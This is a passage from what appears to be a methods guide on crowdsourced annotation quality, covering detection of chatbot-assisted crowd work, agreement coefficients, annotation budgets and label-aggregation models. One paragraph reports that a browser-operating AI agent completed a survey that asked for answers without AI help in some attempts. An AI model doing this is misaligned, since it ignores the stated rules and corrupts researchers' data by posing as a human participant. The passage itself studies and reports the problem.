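The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. It matched their ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions, and the rate did not rise over that period. About 68% of them had used it for a submission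 at least once, but the most frequent 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which are what most annotation tasks collect. The true rate could be higher, since most of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

The share of participants who use a language model seems to depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers had no way to confirm their suspicions. Their count also included people who said they had used AI, some of whom may have been clicking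 at random.

Work that software completes without any human is a separate problem. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study that found signs of it in under 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot examine. The study's lead author attributed the Mechanical Turk responses to older, cruder bots because their quality was so poor.

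### Which checks detect a language model

Payment decisions filtered out almost no AI-assisted work. Requesters approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, about the same rate as for other work. Where the instructions clearly forbade AI, 60 of the AI-assisted submissions had a payment decision, and requesters approved all of them. These results reflect the checks that requesters chose to use, so they do not show how well a well-designed set of checks would work.

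Standard attention checks are a poor defence against annotators who use language models, because models follow written instructions well. In *Real-World Summarization*, 76% of crowd workers failed a check that Gemma3 and o3-mini passed. Gold questions have a similar weakness if the model knows the answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, only 67% of suspected model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. Chatbots answered the same question correctly, so the suspected users had probably used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

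Response times are less useful than many researchers assume. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed language-model use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, participants suspected of using language models took longer than the others, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that a speed check would have found them.

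The most useful signal was copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, or who pasted something into every open question. Annotators who only choose labels have nothing to paste, so a project can detect at most their copying. The annotation interface in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged anyone who selected and copied a post, but annotators can avoid this by taking a screenshot. People can also copy text for innocent reasons, such as to look up a word. Potato warns against automatic rejection based on typing patterns, which can look odd when someone uses dictation or assistive technology.

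Open questions with no right answer can also help. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected of using a language model, 16 named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. These typical answers will change as models change. Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, it reduced suspected model use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

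Asking people not to use AI may also stop some AI agents from answering. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three AI agents that can operate a web browser attempt the survey. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Google's and Anthropic's agents refused every time, but Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts, so a cheater could choose an agent that is less likely to refuse.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting annotators who copy from a language model on tasks with fixed labels. Ordinary agreement can make these cheaters look good, since two people who copy from the same model agree with each other. The test therefore has a model label the items too, and checks for agreement between annotators that the model's labels cannot explain.

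Suppose annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers, A or B, and the model labels 100 of the items A. On these items, one annotator copies the model and always chooses A, while a careful colleague chooses A on 70 and B on 30, so the two agree 70% of the time. The copier's choice on one of these items also matches the colleague's choice on a different one 70% of the time. The score is the same-item rate minus the different-item rate, which is zero here. Now suppose two careful annotators each choose A on 70 of the 100 items and agree on 80. Their choices on different items match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their score is 0.22. They must have noticed something in the texts that the model's labels do not reflect.

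Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. They measured how often a randomly chosen honest annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than chance. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, plain agreement reached 65% and the new score 85%. On toxicity labels, an existing method that corrects for chance agreement already reached 89%, and the new score 91%.

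The simulated cheaters copied every answer from a model that the researchers also had. Real cheaters may use a different model, which makes the test less effective, or ask a model for help with only a few items. The test also fails on tasks where the model is usually right, because careful annotators will agree with it and with one another, and so score close to zero. Even on a subjective task, an honest annotator whose taste matches the model's will look like a cheater. A low score can therefore justify checking someone's work more closely, but not refusing to pay for it.

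## Measuring agreement between annotators

After removing careless and dishonest annotators, a project can calculate how much the rest agree. Agreement coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement and whether they give partial credit for labels that are close but not identical.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across tasks. Two people who pick at random will agree on about 50% of items if there are two labels, but on only 12.5% if there are eight. Klie and colleagues therefore advise against reporting it alone.

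Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It suits two annotators who have labelled the same items with unordered labels, such as "offensive" and "harmless":

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the annotators would match if each used every label at their usual rate but ignored the texts. It is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates for each label and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

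Suppose two annotators label two batches of 100 posts and agree on 90 posts in each.

| | Balanced batch | Batch with a rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "harmless" | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first annotator chose "offensive" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second annotator chose "offensive" | 5 | 5 |
| Both chose "offensive" | 45 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
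| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced batch, each annotator calls half the posts offensive, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. In the other batch, each annotator calls only 5% of the posts offensive. Two people labeling posts at random at that rate would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, slightly more than these two annotators did.

### Rare labels

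In the example above, the low kappa is a useful warning despite the high raw agreement. The two annotators called ten posts offensive between them and never chose the same one, so their labels are nearly worthless if the project wants to find offensive posts. Many researchers nevertheless see a low kappa beside high raw agreement as a flaw in the statistic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models used as safety annotators, also reports percent agreement because kappa and alpha may be deflated when one label dominates.

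Calculating agreement separately for each label makes the problem clear. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items that both annotators gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two annotators used it. For "harmless" this is 180 / 190, or 95%, and for "offensive" it is 0 / 10, or 0%.

Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If both annotators had called one of the 90 harmless posts offensive, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.11. The same change in the balanced batch would have left it at 0.80. The best remedy is to have annotators label more items that are likely to have the rare label.

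Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Bennett's S assumes that all labels are equally likely and gives 0.80 for both batches. Gwet's AC1 gives 0.89 for the batch with the rare label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes AC1 as more stable when labels are unbalanced, but a reader who saw only the 0.89 could not tell that the annotators had failed to agree on a single offensive post.

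### More annotators and numerical ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree:

P_i = Σ n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n (n − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of annotators per item, and n_ij is the number who gave item i the label j. In the donut scene, two of three students chose surprise, so P_i is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. In the dinner scene, all three chose different emotions, so P_i is 0. The average of P_i over all items replaces p_o in the kappa formula. The expected agreement is Σ p_j², where p_j is label j's share of all the annotations.

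Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of annotations for every item, but different people can supply them. According to Klie and colleagues, it assumes a random selection of annotators for each item and does not suit projects in which the same people label everything. It also pools how often all the annotators use each label, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's rates separate. Suppose one annotator calls 60 of 100 posts offensive, and another calls 40 of those 60 offensive and no others. They agree on 80 posts, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, while pooling their rates gives 0.60.

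Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The project chooses the distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality measures for medical AI, gives the full formula:

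α = 1 − (n − 1) Σ o_xy δ_xy / Σ n_x n_y δ_xy

The sums run over all pairs of values x and y, and δ_xy is the distance between them. The total number of labels is n, of which n_x have the value x, and o_xy counts how often x and y occur together on an item, weighted so that each annotation counts once. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing annotations, although an item with only one label does not contribute to it.

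The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. Suppose two people rate five charts from 1 to 5, and their pairs of scores are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 5). If the scores are treated as unordered labels, D_o is 0.8, D_e is 0.89 and alpha is only 0.10. With squared differences, D_o is still 0.8 but D_e is 4.44, so alpha is 0.82. Alpha is higher in the second case because squared differences count near misses as small disagreements, and the two scores were never more than one point apart, even though they matched on only one chart.

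The intraclass correlation (ICC) is another measure for numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between items rather than from the annotators. Its simplest version is

ICC(1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) W)

where k is the number of ratings per item, B is k times the variance of the items' average scores, and W is the average variance within an item. For the five charts, B is 4.5 and W is 0.4, so the ICC is 4.1 / 4.9 = 0.84.

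ICC(1) suits projects in which different people rate each item. If the same people rate everything, the choice of ICC depends on whether one person's habit of scoring higher should count as disagreement. Suppose one annotator gives three texts scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1, because both annotators rank and space the texts identically, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33. Ordinary correlation would also be 1, which is why Klie and colleagues prefer the ICC as a measure of agreement.

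| Measure | Annotators | Data | Main requirement or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | Unordered labels | Chance agreement doesn't matter |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered labels | Both label every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Unordered labels | The same number of annotations per item, from a random selection of people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Labels, ranks or numbers | A suitable distance between labels |
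| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numbers | Roughly normal scores and the right version for the design |

None of these fits well when annotators mark phrases in a text, because they may choose different phrases. Projects often use F1 instead, which is twice the number of phrases that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of their individual counts. If one marks ten phrases, the other marks eight, and six are identical, F1 is 12 / 18 = 0.67. F1 doesn't correct for chance and usually gives no credit for partial overlap, but some versions of alpha do count partial overlap.

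### Competing thresholds

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a published scale, but the scales conflict. Klie and colleagues collected several of them.

| Source | Proposed reading |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Banerjee and colleagues (1999) | 0.40–0.75 fair to good, above 0.75 excellent |
| Krippendorff (2004) | below 0.667 unreliable, 0.667–0.80 for tentative conclusions only, 0.80 or more reliable |

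A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on the first scale and unreliable on the last. Krippendorff later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and recommended 0.90. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes anything above 0.6 as generally acceptable.

Klie and colleagues object that these boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. The effect of rare labels supports their objection. Suppose two annotators label posts as offensive or not, and each independently mislabels 5% of them. If half the posts are offensive, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5% are offensive, it will be about 0.45, even though the annotators are just as accurate. With a fixed threshold between those values, only the first dataset would pass.

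The thresholds have some practical support. Klie and colleagues cite Artstein and Poesio, who found in their own experience that datasets with agreement below about 0.8 tended to be unreliable. But comparing agreement with that of earlier projects on the same task, with a similar mix of labels, is more informative than using a general scale. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) propose repeating the annotation and using the results as the benchmark. They released 4 million judgments of facial expressions for this purpose.

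### When agreement misleads

Agreement can fall when the labels get better. Suppose that in the balanced batch, ten of the 45 posts that both annotators called offensive quote an insult only to complain about it. Such posts are harmless under the guidelines, but both annotators overlooked this rule. If one of them rereads the guidelines and corrects all ten labels, kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.60. A manager who watched only kappa would think this annotator had become worse. James also warns that tight deadlines can raise agreement because rushed people rely on the same superficial cues.

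Careful annotators can also have low agreement. In the earlier example of 100 posts, 30 of which divide honest annotators evenly, two careful people would have a kappa of only about 0.41. More care wouldn't raise it, because the remaining disagreement is legitimate. Adding annotators can lower agreement too. Klie and colleagues explain that a small group often doesn't cover the full range of possible answers, so its agreement is an overestimate.

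Even when individuals disagree a lot, their average can be reliable. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had new workers repeat the whole annotation of WordSim-353 twice. This benchmark contains 353 word pairs, and each published similarity score is the average of 13 people's ratings. Alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 when comparing one rating per pair from each, but 0.940 when comparing averages of 13.

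The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this improvement from the reliability of a single rating:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

ICC(1), the reliability of a single rating, is 0.59 in the original dataset. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.81 for the average of three ratings and 0.95 for the average of 13, so the first few extra ratings help most. Wong and Paritosh found that the formula's predictions closely matched their results even when they estimated ICC(1) from only two ratings per pair. The formula doesn't work for majority votes on unordered labels. To measure the reliability of those votes, a project has to repeat the annotation or simulate a repetition from existing labels.

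Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, since the single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the other, higher figure describes the published scores. The higher figure does not measure whether the average is meaningful. If half of the annotators rate a joke 2 for funniness and the other half rate it 8, large groups will consistently produce an average near 5, even though nobody gave that rating.

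### Finding the source of disagreement

A confusion matrix, which counts how often each combination of two annotators' labels occurs, can often show where disagreement comes from, which a single coefficient for the whole dataset cannot. In this invented example, two people label the emotion in 100 scenes.

| First annotator | Second: anger | Second: surprise | Second: sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 25 | 14 | 1 |
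| Surprise | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Sadness | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Kappa is 0.72, and 14 of the 19 disagreements are scenes that the first annotator called anger and the second called surprise. Since the opposite happened only once, the annotators probably apply different rules for when surprise becomes anger. If both kinds of disagreement were equally common, an unclear boundary between the labels would be a more likely cause. Project staff can discuss these 14 scenes with the annotators and add a rule if one is missing.

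It could also merge the two labels, which Klie and colleagues mention as a possible solution when annotators cannot tell categories apart. Kappa would rise to 0.90, but the dataset would no longer distinguish anger from surprise. Merging is a poor choice if the labels are being collected to capture that distinction.

With three or more annotators, it helps to calculate kappa for each pair. If Ana and Ben have a kappa of 0.75 with each other but only about 0.3 with Carla, she may have misunderstood the guidelines, or she may be the only one following them. Reading 20 of the items on which she differs will usually show which explanation is right. Removing her because of low kappa alone could discard the best labels.

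Agreement on individual items helps a project decide which ones to review. With five annotators, P_i is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for a 4–1 split and 0.4 for a 3–2 split. A project could flag every item below 0.5 or, for numerical ratings, every item whose scores differ by more than two points. With three annotators and two labels, P_i can only be 1 or 1/3, so the project can flag either every split vote or none.

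In the earlier example of 1,000 items, flagging items with split votes instead of deleting them would let reviewers correct the errors and keep the items with legitimate disagreement. Unanimous errors would not be flagged, so only the final audit could catch them. Klie and colleagues advise inspecting flagged items by hand and finding out why annotators disagreed before removing anything.

### How precise is the coefficient?

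An agreement coefficient such as kappa, calculated from a small sample, can be far from the value that more data would give. A bootstrap interval estimates this uncertainty. If the sample has 100 labelled items, a program draws 100 items from it at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each item's labels together. It calculates kappa for the drawn items, then repeats the draw and the calculation perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

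For the balanced batch, the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.90. True agreement could therefore be low enough that Krippendorff would accept only tentative conclusions, or high enough to meet his strictest standard. Annotating four times as many items would roughly halve the interval's width.

Resampling can fail when a label is rare. In the batch where the annotators never agreed that a post was offensive, no resample can contain such an agreement, so kappa is always zero or less. The interval looks narrow, but a single shared "offensive" label would have raised kappa to 0.11.

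Resampling only the items also ignores the fact that each annotator labels many of them. If a project happens to hire unusually strict people, their strictness affects the whole dataset. Resampling the annotators as well accounts for this. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters when researchers use human labels to compare two models. In a set of toxicity ratings, each group of annotators had labelled a batch of 20 comments. The simulation needed 500 annotations to detect a difference in accuracy between the models when it ignored these groups, and 2,500 when it kept them together.

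### More items or more annotators per item

With money for 3,000 annotations, a project can label 3,000 items once, 1,000 items three times or 100 items 30 times. The best choice depends on what the labels are for.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two models on a binary classification task, if the budget is large enough. Suppose one model is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other, and each annotation is correct 80% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the measured difference, on average, to 6 points with single labels and 7.9 points with a majority vote of three, which is correct 89.6% of the time. The vote makes the difference 1.32 times as large. For the same money, single labels cover three times as many items, which reduces random error by a factor of about 1.73, so the extra items help more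 than the more accurate labels.

Dorner and Hardt assume that every item has one correct answer, that annotators do better than chance, and that unlabelled texts cost little. Their result can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse model. It applies to comparing finished models, not to training them, although they cite experiments in which using more items also worked better for fine-tuning language models.

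Measuring how well a model predicts the whole range of human answers takes more annotators per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice of how many annotators to assign each item, based on label patterns from real datasets. One simulated model answered exactly like the human population, while the other mixed in 30% random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget that reliably told the two models apart. They scored the models on accuracy, which compares majority votes, and on total variation, which adds up the differences between the model's and the humans' shares for each label.

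| Data | Accuracy: total annotations | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total annotations | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two annotations per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five datasets, in line with Dorner and Hardt's theorem. For total variation, the best number was between 40 and 240. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty, concluded in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

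The very high numbers of annotations per item in the table may not suit real benchmarks. At 120 annotations per item, a budget of 1,000 covers only eight comments, and the last row of the table covers a single tweet. That may be enough to separate two simulated models, but a real benchmark has to cover many topics and kinds of text. The simulated models also answered each item as many times as the humans did, which often doesn't happen in real evaluations. The result also depends on the statistical method. The numbers in the table gave the lowest p-values, the strongest evidence that the models differed, but the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation came from only one to eight annotations per item. Pandita and colleagues had not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

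A project that collects only one label per item cannot measure agreement or flag disputed items. If it mainly needs accuracy scores, it can label most items once and give a random few hundred to several annotators. It can then measure agreement on the shared items and still have a large dataset.

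## Combining several labels into one

Projects that collect several annotations per item usually still publish only one gold label per item, and most choose it by majority vote. Klie and colleagues surveyed published datasets and found only three whose creators reported using a probabilistic model instead. These models estimate each annotator's accuracy and weight the annotations accordingly, so the published label can sometimes be one that only a minority of annotators chose.

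### Majority voting

Suppose three annotators each answer a yes/no item correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Five such annotators would reach 94.2%. Adding a fourth annotator to three helps little, because the extra vote can only confirm a 2–1 result or tie it.

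The improvement depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If all three people always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. Real errors often cluster on hard items. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) mentions a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names. Suppose one item in five is misleading, and each annotator gets 95% of the ordinary items right but only 20% of the misleading ones. Each annotator is still 80% accurate overall, but a majority of three is right on only 81.5% of items. A majority of five does slightly worse, at 81.1%, because it is wrong more often on the misleading items.

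Voting is also less reliable for rare labels. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that, for yes/no items and annotators who share one error rate below 50%, the majority vote is optimal if each label's share of the items is larger than the error rate. With a 20% error rate, the rarer label must therefore cover more than 20% of the items. At that error rate, if only 5% of posts are offensive, a post with a 2–1 vote for "offensive" has only a 17% chance of being offensive. An offensive post produces that particular set of answers with probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064, and a harmless post with probability 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0304.

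### Weighting annotators by accuracy

Now suppose the annotators differ in accuracy. Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone answers. Ana says yes, and Ben and Carla say no.

If the correct answer is yes, Ana was right and the other two were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability of these answers is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore

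0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

and Ana overrules the majority. A plain vote among these three people would be right 79% of the time, less often than Ana alone.

The calculation also works one annotation at a time. The probability of yes is 0.9 after Ana's answer, 0.86 after Ben's and 0.8 after Carla's. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that collects labels from several sources and updates its probabilities this way. A project could use the current probability to decide which items need another annotation.

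The result depends on how well the annotators' accuracies are estimated. If Ana were right only 70% of the time, the probability of yes would be 0.51, and her answer would barely outweigh the other two.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Gold questions can be used to measure each annotator's accuracy, but a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates it from the annotations alone. They designed the model to reconcile patient histories taken by several doctors.

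Annotators' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree. Ana would agree with Ben on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and with Carla equally often, while Ben and Carla would agree on only 52%. If the two answers are equally common, and each person's mistakes are independent of the others' and equally likely on both answers, the only accuracies above 50% that fit these three rates are 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Carla. Telling 58% from 52% takes many shared items, however, because with 100 items chance alone can move each rate by about ten points.

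The full model gives each annotator a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. Here the matrix compares the annotator with the unknown correct label, not with another person. For each correct label, it holds the probability of every label the annotator might choose. The estimation has four steps:

1. Give each item starting probabilities, such as its shares of the vote. A 2–1 split becomes 0.67 and 0.33.
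2. Estimate how common each label is and fill in the confusion matrices, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities. If an annotator's posts have probabilities of being offensive that add up to 20, and the posts this person called offensive account for 15 of that, the matrix entry is 0.75.
3. Recalculate each item's probabilities. For each possible label, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would have answered as they did, then scale the results to add up to 1.
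4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

In Passonneau and Carpenter's example of step 3, label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for the rest.

| Annotator | Chooses 1 when 1 is correct | Chooses 1 when 2 is correct | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

For label 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For label 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Label 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three annotators chose label 1. Label 1 is rare, and both annotators who chose it overuse it.

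A confusion matrix also removes the influence of annotators who never read the text. Someone who always answers "harmless" is equally likely to give that answer whatever the correct label is. Their answer therefore multiplies the product for each possible label by the same amount and doesn't affect the result, whereas a vote would count it in full.

Dawid and Skene's model shares a weakness with voting because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given the correct label. Suppose Ben and Carla are still 60% accurate but share most of their mistakes, so that they agree on 90% of items. Estimating accuracy from agreement rates would now give 95% for Ben and Carla and 59% for Ana.

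### MACE

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler model for crowd work. MACE assumes that an annotator either knows the correct label and gives it, or ignores the text and picks from a personal set of habits. If t is the share of items on which the annotator is trustworthy, and h(y) is how often this person picks label y when not reading, then

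P(y) = t + (1 − t) h(y) if y is correct, and (1 − t) h(y) if it is not.

An annotator with t = 0.8 who otherwise picks uniformly at random among three labels is right 87% of the time. An annotator who always clicks "harmless" has t = 0 and h("harmless") = 1. Like Dawid–Skene, MACE alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' parameters.

MACE's simplicity helps when each annotator has labelled few items. With eight emotions, a Dawid–Skene matrix has 56 free parameters per annotator, while MACE has eight. But MACE cannot properly describe a careful annotator who often mistakes surprise for anger and makes no other mistakes, because it treats those mistakes as answers given without reading the text.

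On three language tasks with factual answers, MACE's estimates of annotators' trustworthiness correlated with their true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. Each annotator's average kappa with the others correlated less strongly, at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. Hovy and colleagues also simulated pools full of spammers, and MACE needed fewer good annotators than voting did to recover the correct labels. Spammers who always chose the first label were harder to overcome than those who chose at random.

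### How much the models improve on a vote

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) tested six models against majority voting on four datasets. The table gives the share of items on which each method matched the gold label.

| Task | Items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Does a phrase refer to something new in the text? (four labels) | 5,892 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
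| How are two events related in time? | 462 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Which sense does a word have? | 177 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The largest gain came on the phrase task, whose labels came from an online game. A few skilled players supplied most of the annotations, and many weaker players supplied the rest. Some players admitted to spamming, and they almost always chose the most common label. On the word-sense task, nearly everyone was right, so a model had nothing to improve. *WSD / # WordNet senses / Mechanical Turk* (Van Durme, 2013) quotes the dataset's creators, who report that the crowd's vote differed from the gold label on only one item, by nine to one, and that the gold label was wrong.

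More recent results are similar. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared methods on six datasets, including two of text. On film reviews with five or six annotations each, the vote had an F1 score of 0.889, and Dawid–Skene and MACE both scored about 0.915. F1 is close to accuracy here because the two labels were equally common. On pictures with about 51 annotations each, every method scored 0.99. On another set of pictures with only three annotations each, Dawid–Skene scored 0.908, slightly below the vote's 0.912.

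Simulations show larger gains. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid–Skene beat voting by six to seven percentage points with three, five or seven annotations per item. The lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulation left out deliberately wrong annotators. The simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so real projects should expect smaller gains. The same simulation tested a simpler rule that gives each person one weight based on agreement with the group. With three annotations per item, this rule did no better than a plain vote, because each person supplied a third of the consensus used to judge them.

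A model is therefore most useful when annotators differ widely in skill and have each labelled many items. If they are all good, a vote does just as well and is easier to explain.

Another reason Passonneau and Carpenter used Dawid–Skene is that it gives every label a probability. They had crowd workers choose the dictionary sense of 45 words in about 1,000 sentences per word, and collected up to 25 annotations for each sentence. Trained students had previously done the same task, and their agreement (alpha) was below 0.50 on 20 of the words. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of its labels a probability above 0.99. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

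These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, however, and they become extreme when there are many annotations. With 25 independent annotators who are each 80% accurate, even a 15–10 split gives the majority label a probability of 99.9%. That figure is far too high if the annotators share a misunderstanding. For the verb "meet", the students often chose the sense of filling a need where the crowd preferred satisfying a condition. A later edition of the dictionary dropped the crowd's sense, so the two senses may never have been clearly distinct.

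### Choosing items for expert review

Item probabilities can rank items for review more finely than votes can. If Ana says yes, three patterns of answers are possible among Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | yes or no | the opposite of Ben | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.80 |

Their votes would be split on 66% of items, which may be too many for an expert to read. Ana's label differs from all the others on only 18% of items, and those items contain 36% of the errors in the model's labels. If the expert has limited time, those items are the best ones to start with.

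With a threshold of 0.9, MACE leaves the least certain 10% of items blank, and the project can send these to an expert. For the 800 sentence pairs in the results table above, Hovy and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 93% on all items to 96% on the 90% that MACE labeled. These rounded figures imply that about 27 of the 56 errors were among the 80 blank items. An expert who read only those 80 would find roughly half of the errors, leaving the rest for the final audit.

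### When the minority has a point

All of these methods assume that each item has one correct label. Suppose ten careful annotators judge 100 posts, of which 60 are plainly harmless and 20 are plainly offensive. The other 20 contain a slur that the writer may be using about their own group. Seven annotators label all 20 of these posts harmless, and the other three label all 20 offensive.

Dawid–Skene would label the 20 disputed posts "harmless". The three dissenters would then appear to have called 20 of 80 harmless posts offensive, an error rate of 25%, while the other seven would appear to have made no errors. MACE would model the dissenters as ignoring the text on a quarter of the posts and clicking "offensive" each time. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be biased against people with valid minority views.

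Because the seven annotators appear never to make mistakes, the model gives the disputed posts a probability close to 1 of being harmless, so none of them would reach an expert. A simple count of votes would at least have shown a 7–3 split. The outcome also depends on who is hired, since seven people with the other view would have reversed it. Tests against gold labels cannot reveal the problem, because a gold label also allows only one answer.

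If a prescriptive project's guidelines call such posts harmless, overruling the three dissenters is correct. Dawid–Skene also keeps their answers in use, whereas removing them from the project would discard those answers. It estimates that they use "offensive" more freely and still draws information from their answers on other posts. But it uses that information to predict the majority's label, so the combined labels don't include the dissenters' own reading.

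Some models allow for difficult items. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

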